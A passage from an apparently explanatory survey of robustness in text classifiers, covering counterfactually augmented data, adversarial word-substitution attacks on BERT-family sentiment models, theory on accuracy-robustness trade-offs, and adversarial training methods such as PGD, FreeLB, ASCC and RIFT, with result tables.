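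Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace this to the narrow range of edits people make. To apply their argument to sentiment, suppose an editor changes "funny and never drags" to "dull and never drags". "Never drags" is real praise, but it now appears once with each label, just as the film's title or genre would. A model trained on such pairs learns to rely on "funny" and "dull" and to ignore "never drags". Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that training on edits can be worse than training without them if the edits cover too little of the genuine evidence.

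They then tested this on RoBERTa by sorting edited inference pairs by type, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word or adding a negation. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on negation edits, where a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 69.3%. Training on more types of edit, with the amount of data fixed, improved accuracy on a different inference dataset.

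Even with all the edit types combined, the benefit disappeared above about 2,000 examples. On the other inference dataset, training on the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits also strengthened one known spurious cue, because editors often produced contradictions by adding a negation. On challenge examples where a negation didn't signal a contradiction, training on the edits lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6%.

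It is uncertain how far this carries over to reviews. The 2019 sentiment experiments used small training sets, and most of those experiments would probably have shown smaller gains with more data. But reviewers use much the same words of praise and criticism, so what a model learns from one edited review may apply to many others. In natural language inference, by contrast, the decisive detail can be anything from a number to a verb.

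Software can produce a wider range of edits than crowdworkers. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite IMDB reviews without keeping the changes minimal. Models trained on these rewrites were more accurate on most other kinds of review than models trained on the crowdworkers' edits, but less accurate on human-written counterfactuals. Both results fit the idea that a model benefits from varied edits and also learns the editors' style.

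Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, generated edits by replacing words with their antonyms. Replacing only one word can produce nonsense, such as "a boring and important film" from "an interesting and important film", so their method searches for groups of up to three words that together have the largest effect on the prediction. They trained models on each of eight review datasets and tested each model on four datasets, including its own. On average across these tests, the method raised BERT's accuracy from 79.2% to 83.1% and RoBERTa's from 80.5% to 86.0%. RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model, gained at least as much as BERT, unlike in the inference experiments.

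More recent methods use large language models to rewrite texts. *SALAD* (2025) prompts a model to reverse a text's label with small changes, and directs it to the kinds of words that most affect accuracy. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) adds checks on the edits. Its task is to classify the opinion expressed about one aspect of a product or service, such as a restaurant's food.

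| Training data | Ordinary test accuracy | Score on counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 87.2% | 62.8% |
| With edits from a prompt alone | | 68.7% |
| With checked edits | 88.4% | 74.6% |

Checking the edits raised scores on counterfactual pairs by about six points, roughly as much as using unchecked edits had raised them over using none. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. As in the 2019 study, a model trained on counterfactuals has an advantage when it is also tested on them.

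*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses a harder test, training on edits from language models and testing on edits by people. Accuracy generally improved on SIB200, a topic-classification dataset, but fell on English inference. The results therefore still seem to differ by task, even with better editing tools.

### Does reliance on cues explain successful attacks?

The link is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. *CLINE* gives an example of how it might work. BERT correctly labels "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller" negative. If "lastly" replaces "ultimately", BERT switches to positive, although the film is still unsatisfying. If "satisfying" replaces "unsatisfying", BERT still predicts negative. Both errors would follow if BERT had learned to associate "ultimately" with criticism, much as FinBERT seemed to associate "fell" with bad news.

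TextFooler did far less damage to BERT when it chose words at random, which also fits this explanation. And the LSTM-type models, which lost more accuracy than BERT on revised reviews, were also less accurate than BERT under attack.

BERT classified 82.2% of the revised reviews correctly, compared with 13.6% of IMDB reviews under TextFooler in the 2019 experiment. Part of the difference arises because TextFooler uses the classifier's responses to search for edits that cause errors, while a human editor rewrites a review without seeing those responses. A classifier can therefore do well on counterfactual edits and still have many weaknesses that a search would find. Spurious cues seem unlikely to explain most successful attacks on SST-2, where only one of the 50 words that most influenced BERT's predictions was spurious.

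If reliance on cues caused both kinds of error, training that reduces one should usually reduce the other. Chen, Ji and Evans tested this in *Balanced Adversarial Training* (EMNLP 2022), but on inference and duplicate-question detection, not sentiment. They call a model "fickle" if it changes its label after a harmless synonym swap and "obstinate" if it keeps its label after an antonym has changed the correct answer. Their antonym attack can replace only one word.

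The table gives attack success rates on an inference dataset. A2T training uses texts altered by the A2T attack. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms throughout training. The balanced method trains the model to keep a text's vector close to its synonym version's vector and away from its antonym version's vector.

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
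|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much less fickle but more obstinate. A model can evidently resist synonym attacks by responding less to words in general, without distinguishing their meanings any better. The choice of synonyms may also explain some of the increase in obstinacy. Chen and colleagues took them from ordinary word vectors rather than vectors adjusted for finding synonyms, so the training may have taught the models to treat some antonyms as interchangeable.

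The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. A2T training reduced fickleness and changed obstinacy by at most about a point. Balanced training reduced both, but it used both kinds of example, so this result doesn't show that the errors share a cause.

The evidence on sentiment shows the same pattern but is much weaker. Wang, Ding and colleagues trained models on IMDB with FreeLB, which slightly alters the word vectors during training. BERT's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9% on reviews altered by TextFooler but fell from 89.8% to 87.7% on contrast edits. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 1.3 points on the TextFooler reviews and fell by 0.4 on the contrast edits. If the contrast test set had the usual 488 reviews, BERT's loss is about ten reviews and RoBERTa's about two. The team also used TextFooler texts prepared in advance instead of attacking each model afresh, which is why BERT's accuracy on them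 looks so high.

To test directly whether reliance on spurious cues makes a sentiment model more vulnerable to attack, researchers would reduce that reliance and attack the model before and after. Several studies did only half of this. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues hid spurious words during training but tested the models on other kinds of review, without a synonym attack.

Song and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS after ordinary training and after training with their antonym edits, letting the attacks change one to three words. On MR and SST-2, two of the datasets they used, the two versions of BERT had clean accuracy within 0.2 points of each other, so any difference under attack would be almost entirely effective robustness. They report that the edits improved resistance "in most cases", and that the advantage grew with the number of words changed.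 They show the results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

Besides weakening cues with antonym edits, their training used copies of each text with about half of the less important words hidden, and taught the model to represent each copy like the original. This could make a model more resistant to word changes even if it relied on the same cues as before. Song and colleagues didn't measure cue reliance before and after training, and their test without the word-group search covered accuracy on other datasets, not resistance to attacks. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train one model with only the antonym edits and another with only the hidden-word copies, then attack both.

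## Theory: whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

The experiments described so far tested particular trained classifiers, so they can't show whether another classifier could have the same clean accuracy and make far fewer errors under attack. Theorists have studied this question with simplified data, usually with images in mind. Depending on their assumptions about the data and the attacker, they have proved either that accuracy and robustness must conflict or that they need not.

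### A task in which they must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

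With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. For a positive input, the average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it is above zero 99.87% of the time. If p is 95%, a classifier that uses the average has higher clean accuracy than one that uses the strong feature.

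If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, the mean of the average can move from 0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so this shift can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No compromise between these classifiers escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

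accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

If p = 0.95 and clean accuracy is 99%, then δ is 0.01 and robust accuracy can be at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. This limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

The 19% follows from counting cases among 10,000 inputs. The strong feature is right in 9,500 and wrong in 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 errors. It is most robust if it makes them all by following the strong feature in 100 of the 500 cases where that feature disagrees with the weak ones, or one case in five. The attack reverses the weak features, so the strong feature now disagrees with them in the other 9,500 cases. The classifier still follows the strong feature one time in five, which gives 1,900 correct answers. In the remaining 500 cases, all the features point to the wrong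 label, so the classifier gets none right and its overall accuracy is 19%.

### What the theorem assumes

The limit holds for every classifier, even one trained on unlimited data, but it depends on the task. If the strong feature were always right, there would be no conflict. The limit also requires that the attacker be able to shift each weak feature by at least 2η. This shift is tiny compared with the strong feature, but it equals the distance between the two classes' means on each weak feature.

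The attacker must also shift nearly all the weak features. If the same attacker could shift only a tenth of them, the mean of the average would fall from 0.03 to 0.024, and the averaging classifier would still be right 99.2% of the time.

Another assumption is that an attacked input keeps its original label, although its weak features now look exactly like those of the other class. Someone who saw such an input without knowing about the attack would do best to guess the other label.

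Even in this task, most of the averaging classifier's weakness is avoidable. Tsipras and colleagues compare two ways of training a linear classifier, for slightly larger η and p of at most 97.5%. Ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each input, gives an accuracy of p with or without an attack. With p at 95%, robustness therefore requires giving up four or five points of clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack falls below 1% because ordinary training doesn't reward robustness.

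### Strong and weak features in reviews

In a review, the writer's stated opinion is the closest equivalent to the strong feature. It usually matches the label, but one MR snippet that calls a film "empty and unsatisfying" is labeled positive. The weak features would be spurious cues, such as "romantic" and "script", which were associated with praise and criticism, respectively, in the linear models trained on IMDB. Enough such words might help a classifier predict the snippet's unexpected label, but an attacker could use the same words to mislead it.

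The comparison is limited because the attacker in the theorem can't change the strong feature, whereas TextFooler starts with the words that matter most to the classifier, and on SST-2 nearly all of those are sentiment words. A single word replacement can also have a large effect, while the attacker in the theorem needs thousands of small shifts to achieve the same. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* shows an IMDB review in which changing "tedious" to "wordy" lowered an LSTM's probability for the correct label from 99.4% to 40.2%.

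An attacker who substitutes words can't move a word slightly in any chosen direction. If the classifier associates "script" with criticism, the attacker needs a permitted synonym that it associates with praise, and there may be none. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word up to eight near neighbours as replacements. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 24,389 had no permitted neighbour. Still, the typical IMDB review had about 10³¹ permitted rewordings, so a short synonym list for each word doesn't make the attacker weak.

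The theorem also explains little of the measured fragility. With p at 95%, it restricts only classifiers with clean accuracy above 95%, and fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models often score below that on reviews. Wang and Lin's RoBERTa had 93.79% clean accuracy on SST-2 and 7.80% under the TextFooler attack. For the formula to force accuracy that low, p would have to be about 56%, meaning that the stated opinion would match the label only slightly more often than chance, whereas readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues labeled unaltered reviews correctly 88.8% of the time. A necessary conflict of this kind might explain a gap of a few points between clean and attacked accuracy, but it can't plausibly explain one of 86.

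### When the classes are far enough apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which accuracy and robustness need not conflict. It calls data r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. If an attacker can move an input by less than r, the altered input is less than r from its original and more than r from every member of the other class. A classifier that chooses the class with the nearest member is therefore right both before and after the attack.

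Four image datasets met this condition, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, measured by the largest difference in any pixel. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. The data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed are not separated, because normally distributed features can take any value, so the classes overlap.

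The proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that training can produce one. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible member of each class. Also, a gap between the classes in a dataset doesn't guarantee a gap between them across all the images that could occur.

Two IMDB reviews almost never have the same length, so word substitution can't turn one into the other, and the dataset is trivially separated. Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict depends on whether the attack can turn a positive review into a negative one that somebody might have written. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that TextFooler's rules allowed "compelling" to become "unconvincing" in "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". If the altered sentence is still counted as positive, a classifier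 that correctly labels it negative fails under attack, and one that still predicts positive would be wrong if a reviewer had written that sentence. No classifier can avoid this conflict, which arises because the attack's rules allow substitutions that reverse a review's meaning.

A milder overlap limits robustness without forcing a choice between robustness and accuracy. If an attacker may change both "an original film" (praise) and "a weird film" (criticism) to "an odd film", no classifier can label the altered text correctly in both cases, but a classifier can still label both originals correctly. Accuracy under attack then has a ceiling below 100%, which a classifier can reach without giving up clean accuracy.

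Longer chains of synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered making a classifier robust by treating all linked words as the same word. That would have put 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so the classifier could no longer have distinguished praise from criticism. This rules out a crude defence, but it does not prove that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because their attacker can replace each word only with one directly linked to it.

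Even when the classes touch, a weak attacker may do only limited harm. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the most robust one. If the attacker can move inputs by ε, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart when the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart when it has corners. They describe the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but the theorem's proof covers all classifiers.

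Their own result is hard to apply to reviews. It measures the distance between boundaries, not the share of inputs misclassified, and it assumes that inputs vary continuously. With finite data, the guarantee can require up to 1/ε³ᵈ examples for d features, or 10³⁰ examples for ten features and ε = 0.1.

### When there is too little data

Robust training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and every training label is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a three-input linear model.

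Suppose the true rule is 4a + c, so b doesn't matter, and the training set contains only (a, b, c) = (0, 0, 1). Many rules fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest weights, which is c. Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 4, changes the smallest-weight rule to 2a + 2b + c. The weight on a is now closer to 4, but b has a weight it shouldn't have. If the variance of b in ordinary inputs is more than three times that of a, the new rule makes larger errors than the old one. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

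Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew. They also tried robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images that are then added to the data for robust training. They prove that in linear regression this method never increases the error on unaltered inputs. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack. The two columns come from different networks, and the last row uses 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

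| Training on CIFAR-10 | Small pixel changes | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2%, 0.8% | 94.6%, 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 87.3%, 45.8% | 95.0%, 73.9% |
| Adversarial with self-training | 91.8%, 58.5% | 95.8%, 75.1% |

For pixel changes, the extra images recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy and also improved robustness. For rotations and shifts, clean accuracy had not fallen. The paper lists synonym replacement among the changes its theory covers, but all its experiments use images.

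Tsipras and colleagues saw a different trend in their image experiments, where adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data were scarce and lowered it as the training set grew. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that under a weak attack the loss of clean accuracy can first grow with more data and then disappear. Under an attack strong enough to change the true label, the loss remains even with infinite data.

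Robustness can require more data without requiring a loss of accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that in a simple model, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), ordinary learning in that model needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows with √d, where d is the input dimension. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) offers a geometric reason. Many lines may separate two groups of points, but only one stays as far as possible from both, and finding it takes examples near the edge of each group.

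Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, apply the idea to words. "Definitely" may be more common in positive training reviews purely by chance, while "certainly" is not. A classifier that learns this accident gives an attacker a useful synonym. If V words carry no information about the label, the expected number that seem to favour the positive class by more than γ is about

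V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ))

Here γ is the logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequencies in the two classes, σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm due to chance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose there are 10,000 such words and each is expected to appear about 100 times per class. Then σ is about √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14, and about 790 of the words will appear at least 22% more often in positive reviews (γ = 0.2). With ten times as much text, the expected number of such words is below one. But more data won't remove every weak cue. Kuleshov and colleagues mention "awfully", which can intensify praise or criticism but may really be used more often for one than the other. The theory also assumes that the classifier learns the chance associations. This is certain for naive Bayes but less certain for BERT, which has already learned from pretraining how similar "definitely" and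 "certainly" are.

### Telling a necessary conflict from a training problem

The simplest evidence against a necessary conflict between accuracy and robustness is a classifier that improves one without lowering the other. Raman and colleagues produced one by fine-tuning RoBERTa with prompts, so the standard RoBERTa had not reached a point where improving one must lower the other. Such a point could still exist, and a single improvement can't show where it is.

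People are another possible example of an accurate and robust classifier. Readers could usually still tell the sentiment of reviews altered by TextFooler, but it chose changes that would fool a classifier. An attack designed to fool readers would probably fool them more often. Tsipras and colleagues add that models are sometimes more accurate than people on a benchmark because they use fragile features, in which case matching human robustness would mean losing some accuracy. The IMDB reviews used to make the contrast sets show no sign of this, since people and BERT were about equally accurate on them.

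Training accuracy helps show whether a robust model fits its training data poorly or generalises poorly. An adversarially trained image network in Yang and colleagues' experiments scored 99.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 training images but 83.5% on test images, so it fit the training data but generalised poorly. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, often raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On IMDB, a CNN that Jia and colleagues trained for guaranteed robustness scored only 86% on unaltered training reviews, below the 89% that an ordinary CNN scored on test reviews. Larger networks didn't help. Because the robust CNN struggled to fit even its training data, more data alone is unlikely to fix the problem. The cause could be poor optimisation, an overly cautious estimate of what the attacker can do, or word substitutions that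 reverse a review's true label.

Having human readers check the substitutions would show whether the attack's rules cause the loss of clean accuracy. They do if the loss vanishes once the attack may use only swaps that keep the label. If the loss remains, experimenters can train on increasingly large sets of reviews. Too little data would be the likely cause if the loss kept shrinking as the sets grew. If it levelled off, that would suggest a necessary conflict, but only if the classifier fits its training reviews and their altered versions, and if better training methods level off at the same point. Image researchers haven't reached that stage either. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent robust models come closer to ordinary clean accuracy than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial.

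## Training for robustness: gains and costs

Adversarial training adds the kind of altered reviews that fool classifiers, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves out. If a classifier trained this way keeps its accuracy on unaltered reviews, the fragility of ordinary BERT is largely due to its training. If it loses accuracy, part of the robustness gap may come from a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

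### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x̂ in B(x) of L(θ, x̂, y) ]

Here x is a text, y its label, B(x) the set of permitted versions of x, and L the loss. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.1 as written, 0.3 with one synonym and 2.0 with another. Adversarial training updates the model to lower the highest loss, 2.0, whereas ordinary training uses only the loss on the original review, 0.1. After each update, a different version may have the highest loss, so the search for that version has to be repeated.

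A 20-word sentence with five permitted synonyms for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or almost four million billion, which is too many to search exhaustively. Training methods differ mainly in how they approximate the version that is worst for the classifier.

### Three ways to approximate the worst case

The most direct way to train for robustness is to run an existing attack on the training texts and train the model on the altered texts with their original labels. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which TextFooler changes "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", which the model then learns to label negative. The developer can run the attack once before training or repeat it against the current model in every pass through the training data, which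 takes much more computation.

A faster method is to shift the word vectors instead of replacing words. Projected gradient descent (PGD) begins with a small random shift δ. Each step moves δ by α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is then longer than a set limit, PGD shortens it to that limit. After k steps, the model trains on the shifted vectors. FreeLB takes the same steps but trains on the average loss over all of them. TAVAT starts each word's shift from noise specific to that word and also accounts for each word's importance.

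These methods need no list of synonyms, but a shifted vector rarely corresponds to any real word. In *SemRoDe* (2024), Formento, Feng and colleagues ran FreeLB++, a stronger version of FreeLB, with enough steps to shift the vectors closer to different words. In a news item about Tiger Woods, "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". Training with that many steps also made the model less robust.

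ASCC keeps the shifts closer to real substitutions. It replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the word and its synonyms:

x̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

For "dull", the search might produce a mixture of 20% "dull", 10% "boring" and 70% "tedious". An actual substitution gives one word a weight of 1, so the search covers every listed synonym and every mixture of these words. The drawback is that the developer has to choose the synonyms in advance. Wang and Lin object that a defender shouldn't rely on knowing which synonyms an attacker will use.

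### Small shifts bring small gains

Wang and Lin benchmarked PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT with five steps each. They also tested Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling too far. The table shows clean accuracy on SST-2, followed by accuracy under TextFooler.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54%, 6.59% | 93.79%, 7.80% | 95.22%, 8.57% |
| PGD | 92.64%, 8.73% | 94.29%, 8.79% | 94.67%, 8.73% |
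| FreeLB | 91.98%, 8.57% | 95.11%, 6.43% | 95.22%, 10.32% |
| TAVAT | 92.64%, 10.71% | 95.17%, 9.23% | 95.83%, 11.04% |
| Flooding-X | 89.84%, 11.64% | 94.95%, 5.44% | 95.22%, 7.36% |

With FreeLB, BERT classified 8 more of the 1,821 sentences correctly before the attack and 36 more after it, which narrowed its robustness gap from 84.95 points to 83.41. There is no sign of a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but BERT was still hardly robust. Across the three models, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT lowered clean accuracy in one of nine cases, and the largest gain in accuracy under TextFooler was 4.1 points.

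Gains under TextBugger were somewhat larger. TAVAT raised BERT's accuracy from 28.08% to 34.32% and DeBERTa's from 39.65% to 47.01%. On MR under TextFooler, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 3.94% to 12.85% but lowered DeBERTa's from 9.94% to 5.35%. Each figure comes from one training run, so it is hard to tell how much of these changes would recur if training were repeated.

Flooding-X gave BERT the highest accuracy under TextFooler in the table, at a cost of 1.7 points of clean accuracy, but made RoBERTa and DeBERTa easier to attack. If ordinary models became fragile mainly because training drove their loss too low, Flooding-X should have helped all three. (Label smoothing and temperature training, which limit a model's confidence in other ways, score far higher in the same benchmark but raise separate questions about whether the attacks still work properly.)

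### Larger shifts cost accuracy

Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) that small shifts may be too weak. They trained BERT on SST-2 with PGD and FreeLB at step sizes from 0.01 to 0.07. As the step size grew, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, until training no longer converged. Training converged at larger step sizes with FreeLB than with PGD, but PGD reached higher accuracy under attack.

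A short calculation explains the difference. If a step moves the vectors by δ = α × gradient, the loss rises by about δ × gradient, which equals δ²/α. After k steps,

loss on the shifted text ≈ loss on the original text + (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₖ²) / α

PGD trains on this whole sum. FreeLB averages the loss over the steps, so the first shift contributes to every loss in the average and the last to only one. With five steps, the shifts have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 3 instead of PGD's 5. FreeLB therefore gives the original text relatively more weight. The approximation assumes small steps and ignores the limit on the total shift.

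Zhu, Liu and colleagues then let training adjust the weights of the individual shifts, in whichever direction raised the loss, while keeping their total fixed. They report these results for BERT on SST-2:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.32% | 8.14% | 26.83% |
| PGD | 89.11% | 12.96% | 32.22% |
| PGD, adjusted weights | 88.99% | 16.06% | 35.68% |
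| FreeLB | 92.20% | 9.98% | 34.06% |
| FreeLB, adjusted weights | 91.63% | 15.69% | 38.73% |
| TAVAT | 91.40% | 11.93% | 35.89% |
| TAVAT, adjusted weights | 91.51% | 18.46% | 39.60% |

The best version more than doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler and lowered its clean accuracy by less than a point, but a gap of 73 points remained between the two. On IMDB, adjusting the weights changed accuracy under TextFooler by between −1.7 and +0.8 points, so the benefit may be limited to short texts.

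With the number of steps times the step size fixed at 0.4, accuracy under attack peaked at five or six steps. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suspect that more steps make a model robust on its training texts but not on new ones.

PGD lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 3.2 points in this study but raised it by 1.1 in Wang and Lin's. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Wang and Lin trained on 6,920 whole sentences, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues used the larger version of SST-2, with 67,349 texts. That would match the trend Tsipras and colleagues saw in image models. But the two sentiment studies also differ in step size and number of passes, so confirming this would require an experiment that varies only the amount of data.

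### A large gain at a large cost

Training on mixtures of synonyms has produced much larger gains and losses. Dong and colleagues developed the RIFT method in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* and tested it on IMDB by attacking 1,000 reviews with PWWS and a genetic attack. Their baseline defence is ASCC, and RIFT adds a term meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

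| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| BERT, ASCC | 74.6% or 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| BERT, RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 94.9% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| RoBERTa, ASCC | 80.1% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, RIFT | 84.2% | 73.5% | 66.3% |

At these rates, ordinary BERT classifies 931 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and PWWS flips 524 of them, leaving 407. With RIFT, BERT classifies only 783 correctly, but PWWS flips just 82, leaving 701. The robustness gap shrinks by 44.2 points, from 52.4 to 8.2. Higher accuracy under attack accounts for 29.4 of those points, and lower accuracy on the original reviews accounts for the other 14.8.

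A third of the apparent improvement is therefore lost accuracy, which the gap counts as progress. Someone choosing between the two classifiers would want to know how many reviews will come from an attacker. If the share is p, RIFT gives more correct answers overall when

29.4 × p > 14.8 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 33%. For RoBERTa, the same calculation gives 34%. Few review sites face attacks on a third of their reviews, although a filter that people have strong reasons to evade might.

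Several choices in the experiment favour robustness over clean accuracy. The loss has two parts:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label for x) + β × KL(prediction for x, prediction for x̂)

KL measures how much the predictions for the original and altered texts differ. Dong and colleagues set β to 10 on IMDB because that gave the best accuracy under attack, and they used the same criterion to decide when to stop training. A smaller β would give up some robustness for clean accuracy. During training, they also searched for x̂ among the substitutions available to the attacker. FreeLB training in Wang and Lin's benchmark didn't use the attacker's substitutions, which may explain much of the contrast between the two results. The datasets and attacks also differ, so we can't use these results to rank the methods.

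BERT's clean accuracy with ASCC in the table is uncertain. The paper reports it as 74.6% in one place and 78.1% in another, apparently for the same model, since the accuracies under attack are identical. The lower figure is below the model's 74.8% accuracy under the genetic attack, which is impossible on a single set of reviews because a review the model already gets wrong still counts as wrong under attack. The 74.6% figure could come from a different set of reviews or be an error.

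### Does adversarial training make a model forget?

Dong and colleagues attribute part of the loss to forgetting. As fine-tuning moves the weights away from their pretrained values, it can erase general knowledge of language, such as which words are near-synonyms. They argue that adversarial training makes this worse because the altered inputs differ from the pretraining text and because the training needs several times as many passes. In their measurements, the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights kept growing during adversarial training and ended up larger when β was larger.

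That fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Weights can move a long way without losing anything useful, and Dong and colleagues themselves call distance between weights an imperfect measure of forgetting. RIFT therefore compares the models' outputs. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and gives it the original reviews, while the model in training receives the altered ones. For each altered review, the trained model's vector has to match the frozen model's vector for the same review better than its vectors for other reviews in the batch:

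retention loss = average of −log [ exp f(ŝᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(ŝᵢ, tⱼ) ]

Here ŝᵢ is the trained model's vector for altered review i, tⱼ is the frozen model's vector for original review j, and f measures their similarity after a small learned transformation. If the trained model's vectors encoded only whether a review was positive or negative, they would not distinguish one positive review from another, and this loss would be high.

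All the reviews in a comparison have the same label, because with mixed labels the term would also spread the vectors out across both classes, which works against separating positive from negative reviews. Mixing labels lowered BERT's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.1% under the genetic attack and from 70.1% to 69.4% under PWWS.

The full loss adds α times the retention loss (this α is a weight, not PGD's step size). An ablation with BERT on IMDB shows what the term contributes:

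| α | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.05 | 78.4% | 76.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% | 76.2% | 69.5% |

Retention improves robustness a little, up to a point. With BERT, RIFT raised accuracy under PWWS by 29.4 points, of which 1.8 came from its retention term and 27.6 from training on mixtures of synonyms. With RoBERTa, the retention term contributed 3.0 of 20.7 points. Two simpler retention methods did no better than RIFT. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights gave BERT 69.1% accuracy under PWWS, and randomly resetting weights to their pretrained values during training gave 68.8%.

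The retention term also recovers little clean accuracy. If BERT's accuracy with ASCC alone is 78.1%, ASCC lowered it by 15 points and the term recovered 0.2. If it is 74.6%, the term recovered 3.7 of 18.5 points. For RoBERTa, it recovered 4.1 of 14.8 points. Forgetting may account for more of the loss than the term recovered, because the term might preserve the wrong features. But most of the loss probably has another cause, such as synonym lists that include words with a different sentiment, or mixtures of vectors too broad for the model to classify consistently.

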